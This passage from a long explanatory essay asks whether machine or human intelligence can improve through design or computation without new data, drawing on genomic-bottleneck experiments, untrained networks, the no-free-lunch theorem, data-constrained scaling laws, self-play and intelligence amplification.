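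Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and suspects it may even be useful, because a genome with no room for details has to favour wiring rules that work in many situations. He also notes that genomes can be much larger than ours (the marbled lungfish's is about 40 times the size), so we might well have evolved a larger one if it had been a great advantage.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

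Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all of the large network's weights without storing them individually.

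The researchers began with handwritten digits. They trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as possible, and used it to generate a new large network, which they trained in turn. After 500 rounds, a small network with 1,973 adjustable values could generate a large one with 636,010. The newly generated network read 94% of unfamiliar digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. When the small network had 613 values, the score was still 79%.

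On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network with a genome about 92 times smaller than itself scored 76% before any training, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game *BeamRider*, performance was still nearly perfect from the first game when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

These results make it more plausible that a small genome could supply a lot of innate ability. The brain would need much stronger compression, by a factor of several hundred thousand, though the researchers expect their method to compress larger networks further.

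The built-in ability was also quite specialized. The photograph networks started with higher scores but learned no faster than an ordinary network that had already trained to the same level. When the researchers used the digit genome to start a network on pictures of clothing, the network learned a little more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph genome did better, helping a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. Most of the benefit came from the early layers, and copying only the last two made learning slower.

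In another experiment, a simulated cheetah could run well from its first attempt. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, it did poorly at first but adapted faster than a cheetah with ordinary trained weights. This is as we would expect from Zador's account, since innate skill is useful in a world like the one it came from, and an animal in a different one has to learn.

But the small genome was itself produced using data. Each of the 500 rounds used 10,000 training images, so the digit genome came from five million viewings of handwritten digits. The process also had an advantage over real evolution, because the researchers fed the trained weights directly back into the genome. Animals can't pass on what they have learned in this way, and natural selection depends only on which animals survive and reproduce.

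### Networks with untrained weights

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, went further and never trained the weights at all. They looked for wiring so well suited to a task that the exact weights would hardly matter. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tried several values, and kept the wirings that did best on average across those values.

One task was to move a cart along a track so that a hanging pole swung upright and stayed there. With a randomly chosen shared weight, the best wiring scored 515 on average. The best shared weight raised this to 723, and training each weight separately raised it to 932. An ordinary network scored 7 with a random shared weight and 918 after training. In the wiring that Gaier and Ha found, one group of connections reverses the signal for the cart's position, which pushes the cart back towards the middle whenever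 it strays, so the network doesn't have to learn to do this.

The weights still mattered more than the title suggests. When each connection had a different random weight, the score fell to 57. Gaier and Ha had originally hoped that different weights would work, and thought they had succeeded until they found a bug that gave every connection the same weight, which became the starting point for their approach.

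*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* also reports results on handwritten digits. The best wiring read 82% of them correctly when every connection had the same random weight, 92% with the best shared weight, and 94% after training. Ordinary convolutional networks already scored above 99%, so the result was interesting as a demonstration but not useful for reading digits.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took a network with random weights and removed connections until what remained could recognize photographs. A large random network contains so many smaller networks that some of them are likely to work well by chance, just as you could produce any sentence from a long enough page of random letters by crossing out the rest.

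They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. From a network with 69 million weights they kept about 30% of the connections, and the remaining network classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly. This equalled a trained network of about the same size as the part they kept. The full network scored 78.1% when they trained it normally. (The weights in each layer of the untrained network were all the same size, with random signs. When the sizes were random too, the score fell to 68%.)

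In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) kept all the connections in a network and selected a value for each from a few random ones. With eight values per connection, they found a combination that scored 91% on CIFAR-10. They report that such combinations can match networks of the same size with trained weights.

Other researchers have asked whether untrained networks resemble the brain, even if they can't do anything useful. In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared dozens of wide, randomly initialized networks with brain recordings from monkeys and people. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that some convolutional designs matched activity in the visual system nearly as closely as well-known trained models did. This suggests that wiring accounts for a good part of the resemblance previously attributed to training.

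How closely untrained networks match the brain depends on the measurement. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) tested a small convolutional network, with and without training, on 720 pictures that three people had viewed in a scanner. It compared which pairs of pictures produced similar responses in the network and in the brain. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, the untrained network had a correlation of 0.053 with the brain, and the trained one had 0.022. But the difference vanished with smaller pictures, and the trained network did slightly better in a later analysis with standardized units. A single number for each picture's brightness also matched the brain as well as the untrained network did. Training improved the match in a region that processes objects.

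Leutenegger also reports that his trained network scored 75% at recognizing the photographs in CIFAR-10, while the untrained one scored 10%, the same as guessing.

The comparison is a little unfair because the part of the untrained network that names the category was also random. Researchers often avoid this by adding a simple layer and training only that layer. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* uses this method to test how much a convolutional design contributes through its built-in assumptions about space. This is a sensible way to measure the untrained part's contribution, but the system as a whole has then learned something from data.

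### Searching for a design is learning from data

Leutenegger's untrained network had an architecture suited to images, but nobody had fitted any part of that particular network to the task. In the more successful examples, researchers left the weights unchanged and fitted something else.

| Work | Task | Score with untrained weights | Trained comparison | What they fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
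| Gaier and Ha | Handwritten digits | 82% | 94% | The wiring |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | ImageNet | 73.3% | 78.1% | Which connections to keep |
| Aladago and Torresani | CIFAR-10 | 91% | Similar | Which random value to use |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 76% | 89% | The genome |
| Leutenegger | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 75% | Nothing |

Ramanujan and colleagues gave each connection a score and kept the connections with the highest scores. They adjusted the scores by gradient descent on labelled photographs, the same method and data usually used to train weights. The finished network therefore stores what it has learned in the choice of connections. If 30% of connections are kept, each choice to keep or drop one can carry about 0.88 bits, so 69 million choices can carry about 61 million bits. Similarly, choosing one of eight values for each connection stores up to three bits per connection.

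Gaier and Ha used training data, though not gradient descent. Their search for the digit network ran for 4,096 generations of 960 candidates and tested each candidate on 1,000 training images, for a total of almost four billion image evaluations. The ordinary digit network that Shuvaev and colleagues trained reached 98% accuracy after about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million evaluations. The search therefore used roughly 3,000 times as many evaluations and produced a less accurate network. In the car-racing task, a separate network already trained on images first reduced the view of the track to 16 numbers.

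Wiring alone can store a surprising amount, and a network that works as soon as it is switched on may be very useful. But we can learn little from these results about whether someone could design a capable network without data. They show that a network can store experience in its architecture as well as in its weights.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes convolutional designs that, with random weights, matched the brain better than trained image classifiers did. An evolutionary search had selected the designs for how well they matched the brain, so that selection built information about the brain into them.

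### What the no-free-lunch theorem forbids

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for learning, published in 1996, gives a mathematical reason to expect that a successful design must contain some information about its world. Chollet used the theorem in his argument against general intelligence.

In the simplest case, there is a finite set of inputs *X*, and an unknown function *f* gives each input the label 0 or 1. A learner *A* sees the correct labels for a training set *D* and then has to predict the label of an input *x* that is not in *D*. The theorem says that if we average over every possible function and give each the same weight, the chance of a mistake is

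$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}} \sum_f P(A \text{ mislabels } x \mid f, D) = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every learner.

The proof pairs each function with the one that differs from it only at *x*. The learner gets the same training data in both cases, so it makes the same prediction (or chooses between predictions with the same probabilities). Whatever it predicts is right for one function and wrong for the other, so it is wrong half the time on average. Wolpert's general version allows more than two labels and other ways of scoring mistakes.

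Suppose a forager has eaten nineteen red mushrooms and been ill after every one. She expects the twentieth to make her ill too. But of all the ways to distribute poison among twenty mushrooms, exactly two fit her experience, one in which the twentieth is poisonous and one in which it is safe. If both are equally likely, her experience doesn't help her predict better than chance whether the twentieth is poisonous.

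Under the theorem, no learner can do better than the others on average across all conceivable worlds, if each world counts equally. This also applies to a system that never learns, since fixed expectations are another way of making predictions. It follows, Zador writes, that every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution of data.

A learner only has to work in our world, not on average across all conceivable ones. In our world, mushrooms that look alike are often the same species, and neighbouring points in a picture are usually part of the same object. In most conceivable worlds, knowing the label of one thing would not help you predict the label of anything else. A convolutional network does well with pictures because a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. Scrambling the points of every picture in the same way would preserve all the information but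 remove the network's advantage.

So the theorem doesn't rule out a design that is much better than ours in the actual world. It also doesn't determine how much information such a design needs. The rule "expect similar things to behave similarly" takes one line to write down and is useful almost everywhere. But anyone who believes in design without any experience must explain how the designer knows which regularities to build in. If every conceivable world were equally likely, the designer would have no reason to prefer one design to another.

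### Where the information came from

This suggests testing any ability that seems to come from design alone by asking where the information in the design came from.

The spider's built-in knowledge came from the lives and deaths of its ancestors. Deep Blue's came from people who had learned chess, and that of the networks with untrained weights came from the data researchers used to choose their connections. Convolutional networks took part of their design from neuroscientists' discoveries about animal vision. Each system could do something, or was ready to learn it, without experience of its own, but its design drew on experience from elsewhere.

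One complication for this test is that a short description can contain a lot of ability that takes an enormous amount of computation to extract. One of Zador's examples of a simple wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Those rules fit on a page, but AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of games against itself to find a strong network. Computation can replace outside information when the rules are complete, as they are in Go, but a spider's ancestors had no such rules for catching flies.

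Machines also avoid the genomic bottleneck. The 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in Zador's sum would fit in about 460 terabytes, which engineers can copy exactly. An AI that designed its successor could therefore build in everything it had learned, and the successor could start with more knowledge than any newborn animal. If the successor needs to know something about the world that its designer didn't, someone has to work it out from existing knowledge or collect new data.

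## Whether more computation can replace data in machine learning

An AI system that can't get new data can still go over its old data again. This is the same-data reading of "hardware or design alone", in which the system learns from fixed data while its hardware or design improves. It has become a practical matter for developers of language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power developers use for training grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows about 3% a year. If both trends continue, developers will have far more computing power than they can use on new text.

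### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case for computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more and more computation had beaten methods that relied on what researchers knew about the task. Building that knowledge into programs helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and a more general method overtook them once computers were powerful enough to run it. In chess that method was deep search, and in Go it was search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract.

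In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton credits computation with progress in AI because two kinds of method, search and learning, can use it. Better hardware isn't enough by itself, since search needs some way to work out where each move leads, and learning needs something to learn from. Sutton mentions that modern speech recognition systems trained on huge data sets, but he doesn't ask how well they would have done if computers had improved and the data sets had stayed small. A lack of existing data hardly matters in chess and Go, because a program can play as many games against itself as its computer has time for.

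Sutton also disagreed with one version of the claim about design. He thought developers should stop building in ideas about space, objects and other agents, and should build in only methods that can discover such things. This approach would suit a spider badly, since a spider has to hunt soon after it hatches. But a machine can train for a long time before anyone relies on it, if it has enough data.

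### The 2022 scaling formula

How much a larger network gains from a fixed amount of text is something researchers can measure. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one formula to the results:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

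The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is higher the less probability it gave, on average, to the token that came next. *N* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. *A* and *B* set how large these two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

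The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens and can't get more. The third term is then fixed at about 0.34, and only the size of the network can change. The last column of the table converts each loss into the probability the model typically gives the right token.

| Parameters | Loss | Probability of the right token |
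|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.39 | 9.2% |
| 10 billion | 2.19 | 11.2% |
| 1 trillion | 2.07 | 12.7% |
| No limit | 2.03 | 13.1% |

With the training text fixed at 100 billion tokens, going from 10 billion parameters to a trillion takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss by about 0.13. Increasing the network's size further, even without limit, could lower the loss by only another 0.03 or so, to 2.03. By the same formula, a network with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would also reach 2.03, so ten times as much text would lower its loss as much as unlimited size would.

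Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it was clearly the better model. Developers had been using too much of their computation to make models larger and too little to train them on more data.

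The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected constants lower the floor for 100 billion tokens only slightly, from 2.03 to 2.01, but the part of the floor that more data could remove falls from 0.34 to 0.20. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and got different constants, including an *E* of 1.35, with a plausible range from 1.0 to 1.6.

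The formula describes networks that read each token about once and learned by similar methods, so the floor of 2.03 isn't necessarily a limit on what a better method could learn from the same 100 billion tokens.

### Training on the same text again

An obvious way to use more computation without more data is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023. According to the summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that up to four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as training on new text, but after that the gains from further computation shrank quickly.

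Kim and colleagues studied what would happen if a developer had a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text, first taking the usual approach of adding parameters and passes over the text. Both eventually made the networks worse. A network with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text less well than one with 600 million, probably because it had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental details of the training text that don't recur elsewhere.

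Their first remedy was stronger regularization, which is a general name for techniques that discourage overfitting. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. For the largest networks, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Once they had tuned it for each size, larger networks always did better, and the losses followed a simple curve (with *N* in billions):

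$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

As the network grows, the first term vanishes and the loss approaches 3.43. The usual method had never got below 3.75.

The second remedy was ensembling, which meant training several networks on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different reading order, and averaging their predictions. One explanation for why this helps, from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, is that a network tends to learn only one of several useful clues. One network might recognize cars by their wheels and another by their headlights, and together they can use both. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the 3.43 that a single network would approach at unlimited size.

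| Method | Lowest loss | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger regularization, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Regularization and ensembling, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

With the same text and the same basic architecture, better methods and more computation had about the same effect as five times as much data. If text on the web grows by 3% a year, it would take about 55 years to grow fivefold.

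The figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many networks of infinite size. Kim and colleagues got it by extending curves to their limits and then fitting another curve to those limits. The best ensemble they trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much data would. It used roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the compute-efficient choice for 200 million tokens, which is a network of about 10 million parameters trained on them once.

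A lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable system, so they also tested their models on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions. The best ensemble beat the best model from the usual method by about 9 percentage points. In another experiment, they continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight networks, each trained on 4 billion tokens for several passes, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single network trained on all 73 billion tokens by the standard method averaged 39.2%. This comparison slightly overstates the ensemble's advantage because the standard settings were poor. Changing the batch size alone raised the standard method's score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

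In the most surprising result, Kim and colleagues trained a network with 300 million parameters, had it write a lot of text, and trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The second network did much better than the first, roughly matching the 3.43 that regularized networks approach at unlimited size. The generated text added no new information about the world, because everything in it came from the first network's training text or design, so the first network had evidently not learned everything it could from its training text.

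This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that minds can make poor use of the evidence they already have, at least for small language models. It also counts as a gain in intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the improved learner reaches the same skill with less experience. Hardware contributed by making a learning method that uses so much computation practical.

### Whether the gains last at larger scale

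More hardware doesn't help if the method is wrong. Lovelace and colleagues had added a penalty for overfitting to the 2022 formula:

$$P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here *R* is the number of passes, *N* is again the number of parameters, *U* is the number of different tokens, and the other letters are constants. The penalty is zero for a single pass, grows with more passes or a larger network, and shrinks with more text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that, with 100 million tokens, this approach reaches its lowest predicted loss at about 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and that the predicted loss rises with more computation.

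The earlier approach used the same settings, such as weight decay, for every size of network and left out ensembles. Baron and colleagues corrected both and reached a loss of 3.27 at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, compared with 3.35 for the earlier approach at its best. The loss now kept falling as computation increased, but ten times as much computation reduced it by only about 0.07, to just below 3.20.

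Q Labs runs a public competition to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), the company claims a tenfold gain in data efficiency from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. The size of such a gain depends heavily on the quality of the ordinary model used for comparison.

All these experiments are tiny next to the training of the largest models, which read trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated theirs with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the advantage stayed roughly constant, so they expect it to persist with more. Qin and colleagues expect it to shrink. They replaced the data term in the 2022 formula with

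$$\frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

where *D* is the amount of fresh text, *D*′ is the amount of text that the network reads again or reads in paraphrase, and η is the value of a reused token compared with a fresh one. In their experiments, which went up to 600 million parameters and 30 billion fresh tokens, η fell as the network reused more text. The total value of the reused text therefore approached a ceiling, which was lower for larger networks and for those that had more fresh text per parameter.

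For a network with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that rereading could add at most about four times the value of the first reading. For a network with 70 billion parameters and the same ratio, rereading could add only about 0.6 times the value of the first reading. The second figure could easily be wrong, because it extends their curve to a network more than a hundred times as large as any they trained.

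It could also be another floor set by the training method. Qin and colleagues used no ensembles, and they trained in batches of 512 sequences. A batch is the text a network reads before each adjustment of its weights. Min (2026) shows in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that batches of that size work poorly when a network reads the same text repeatedly. A network with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens, stopped improving after 8 passes with batches of 512 sequences, but kept improving for 20 passes with batches of 64. Small batches make each adjustment noisier, which probably makes it harder for the network to memorize incidental details of the text. When Min also cut the documents into different sequences on every pass and applied weight decay to the part of the network that represents individual tokens, the network kept improving for 32 passes.

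Smaller batches make training slower, and more chips can't easily fix this. Developers speed up training by dividing each batch among many chips. A smaller batch leaves less to divide and requires more adjustments that have to happen one after another. Min estimates that a network with 70 billion parameters might need more than 20 years to learn nearly everything it could from 10 trillion tokens. A developer could stop much earlier and accept a worse result, or use larger batches. Faster chips would help much more than additional ones, although additional chips are easier to supply. If one round of self-improvement depended on learning this thoroughly, it could take decades.

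### Text that another model has written

A network can train on new versions of a document instead of repeating the original. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote each web document up to 32 times. Training on the originals and the rewritten versions together was as effective as having 1.48 times as much original text. This figure rose to 1.64 when the researchers joined all the versions of a document into one very long document. It reached 1.80 when the model inserted explanations of how each part of the document follows from what comes before, instead of rewriting it.

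Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting. It had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 75,000 times the 200 million in the experiment, and its rewrites could easily have included information from that training. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think this doesn't explain the whole gain, including that more capable students gained more from the rewritten text. They also expect that a good enough model would gain from writing its own versions, but they used an outside model because none of their own could follow the instructions. Until someone repeats the experiment without an outside model, it is weaker evidence for the same-data reading than the pair of identical networks from 2025, whose text came only from their own training data.

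Qin and colleagues also tested training on paraphrases. The paraphrases helped small networks that had little text, but repeating the original text worked better for larger ones. Their extrapolation suggests that paraphrases would barely help a network with 7 billion parameters or more. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, so perhaps a larger network had little to learn from them.

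### Self-play and answers a computer can check

In some fields a computer can produce unlimited new data. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, extended the method of AlphaGo Zero to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It was given only the rules. Running on about 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, it played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, as many as a person playing ten games a day would play in 12,000 years. After the first four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs.

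AlphaZero had to learn, as the critics say any intelligent system must. But the time it needed depended on the hardware, and on chips a tenth as fast, the same training would have taken nearly four days. When a program generates its experience by computation, faster hardware lets it both gain more experience and process it more thoroughly in the same time. Sutton makes this point about self-play, which he compares to search because both let a program use a lot of computation.

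The games didn't contain any human examples, but their rules provided completely reliable feedback. Programming and mathematics allow similar feedback, because a computer can run a program to see whether it passes a test, or compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the correct one. Since about 2024, developers have trained language models extensively by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding successful attempts.

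People usually supply the problems that a model trains on, but in *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had the model write the problems as well as solve them. The model first writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to check that it works and always gives the same output. The model then has to solve puzzles about such programs. It may have to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or, in the hardest kind of puzzle, write the program from a short description and some of its inputs and outputs. The computer checks each answer by running the code. The model also earns rewards for setting puzzles that it solves sometimes but not always, so the puzzles should get harder as it improves.

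Zhao and colleagues reported that their model did better overall on programming and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero data" in their paper's subtitle describes only the last stage of training, which starts with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A network with random weights couldn't write a working program, so it would have no puzzles to solve and nothing to learn from.

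Researchers disagree about how much such training adds to what the pretrained model could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes a model more reliable. When they allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions with the extra training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that, after much longer training, the trained models solved more problems of some kinds than the originals did. AlphaZero suggests that such training can add new abilities, since it began with random moves and became stronger than any person. But a game of chess always ends with a result to learn from, while a model may fail every attempt at a hard enough mathematical problem and never receive a reward.

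A model trained with a checker also learns only about what the checker tests. Running a program shows what the program does, but however many puzzles the model solves, it won't learn from them whether a new drug damages the liver. A developer could let the model practise on a simulated liver, but the simulation would be only as accurate as what people already knew about livers.

Computers can still check answers in mathematics, programming and much of engineering, and Good's argument requires only that machines be good at designing machines, not at everything. An AI could, for example, practise writing faster software for training networks and measure the result each time. Testing whether a new architecture learns better would require training a network with it, which can take months for a large network.

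### How recent progress divides up

Language models have improved through both better hardware and better design, and researchers have tried to separate the two effects. They usually measure progress in algorithms by how much computation it saves. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. They still attributed more of the overall improvement to the growth of computation than to better algorithms.

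Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem through test results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years or even months, so no single test covers the whole history. The researchers therefore put models and tests on a common scale, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never played each other. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

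Neither kind of estimate isolates the effect of design very well. If two models used the same amount of computation and the newer one is better, the difference is counted as better algorithms, even though some of it may come from cleaner or better-chosen training text.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains in efficiency to particular inventions. Earlier work had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team could account for about 6,930-fold, and most of that came from the switch from the LSTM, which processes text one token after another, to the transformer, which can process many tokens at once during training.

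The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5, which is a harder target. Other improvements, such as a better rule for adjusting the weights, saved about the same proportion of computation at every scale. So the most valuable design change of this period became more valuable as computers improved, and someone who had compared the two architectures only on small computers would have badly underestimated it. Because the gain depended on design and hardware together, it makes little sense to ask how much of it came from each.

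These figures measure savings in computation, and a design that saves a lot of computation need not save much data. The experiments on fixed text are better evidence about data. They found gains of about two to five times, or ten if Q Labs is right, while the estimates for computation run into the thousands. The comparison is rough because developers spent a decade trying to save computation and have only recently begun trying to save data, so there may be easy improvements in data efficiency left.

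More recently, GPT-5 improved on its predecessor, GPT-4.5, apparently with less training computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this drop, the first in the GPT series, very likely occurred, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Epoch, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, attributes it to OpenAI using a smaller model and shifting computation toward post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to make it better at particular kinds of work. Epoch expected the total to rise again with GPT-6.

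GPT-5 shows that a better model doesn't always need more computation. It is weak evidence that a better model needs less learning, because post-training is also training, and developers who expand it need more problems for the model to solve and more ways to grade its answers.

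## Raising human intelligence by altering the brain or adding tools

A person learns to talk, read and do science from far less text than a language model needs, which makes the human brain an attractive starting point compared with building a new mind. *Intelligence amplification* means raising human intellectual ability, either by changing the brain or by giving an unchanged brain better tools. Tools help people who have already learned a great deal, whereas most proposed changes to the brain would come before birth and so could not build on anything the person had learned.

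### Ashby's amplifier

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compared the hope for a genius who could solve society's problems to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. The real advance in physical power came from steam engines, which gave a workman about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles. He wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

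Ashby treated intelligence as *appropriate selection*, or picking the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing answers is easy. He calculated that if you read the collisions of air molecules as a code, those in every cubic centimetre of air produce a correct trigonometric equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every incorrect one, and a mathematician's skill lies in telling the correct equations from the incorrect ones.

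Ashby argued that a machine can select things its designer didn't build it to select, because selection can happen in two stages. If you decide which of two plumbers to phone, you make one bit of selection. Your secretary then finds his number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits. Ashby had built a machine, the Homeostat, that worked this way. Whenever its four needles moved away from the centre, it tried new internal settings from a random list of about 300,000 until the needles stayed at the centre. Ashby had specified the goal, but he didn't know which settings would achieve it.

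In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby showed that when selection happens in stages, the total can never exceed the sum of the stages, so any selection beyond the designer's must come from elsewhere. In his example, a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection to design and then makes 36,500 one-bit corrections in a year. That is about 36 times what the designer supplied, and it is possible only because the thermostat keeps receiving information about the water's temperature. Ashby thought brains develop in the same way. Genes build a fairly simple system that learns, and the environment supplies much of what makes the adult more capable than the genes alone could have specified.

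In *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), Ashby stated the general principle that people and machines alike can select better than chance only "as a consequence of information received and processed". As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a design has to get its information from somewhere. But in Ashby's principle, processing matters as much as receiving, and the amount of information required can be surprisingly small. Ashby estimated that the visible universe contains about 10<sup>73</sup> atoms, and someone who could keep asking which half contains a particular atom would find it in about 243 questions. A mind that asked better questions could therefore need far less experience than we do.

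### Better tools for the same brain

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on computer networks, wanted people and computers to divide the work of thinking. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported tracking his own working hours and finding that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable units, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

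Licklider proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers calculated, plotted and searched. His diary showed that preparation took up 85% of his working time, so he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15) if a computer had done it all instantly. One man's diary is weak evidence, and some of the preparation probably helped him understand the problem, but this would still be a large gain without any change to the brain.

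Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, thought a computer was only part of what people needed. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he listed four ways in which a culture extends people's basic abilities: physical tools, language, methods of working, and training in how to use the other three. He therefore wanted to improve the trained person and all of these together. He pointed out that someone with a normal brain who had grown up without cars or telephones could not drive through traffic or make a phone call without first learning how, step by step.

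Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was what limited most people's intellectual work. He also proposed a loop like Good's, in which researchers would first build tools for computer programmers and then use the improved programming to build better tools. In each round, people would have to learn new ways of working.

In a 2005 chess tournament, players could use any computers they liked, and several grandmasters entered with strong machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. Garry Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines, and concluded that a weak player with a better method could beat a strong player. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little.

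### Choosing among embryos

The most developed proposal for changing the brain is choosing among embryos. A clinic fertilizes several eggs, lets the embryos grow for about five days, and removes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads their DNA and calculates a *polygenic score* for each embryo, which adds up the small estimated effects of a very large number of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing many people's DNA with their test scores or years of schooling. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

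Suppose the score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. About half of that variance lies between siblings, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. The embryos' predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain over choosing at random is

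$$15 \times \sqrt{0.10 \times 0.5} \times 1.54 \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation with other values shows how much depends on the score and how little on having more embryos.

| Variance explained by the score | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 4.2 points | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

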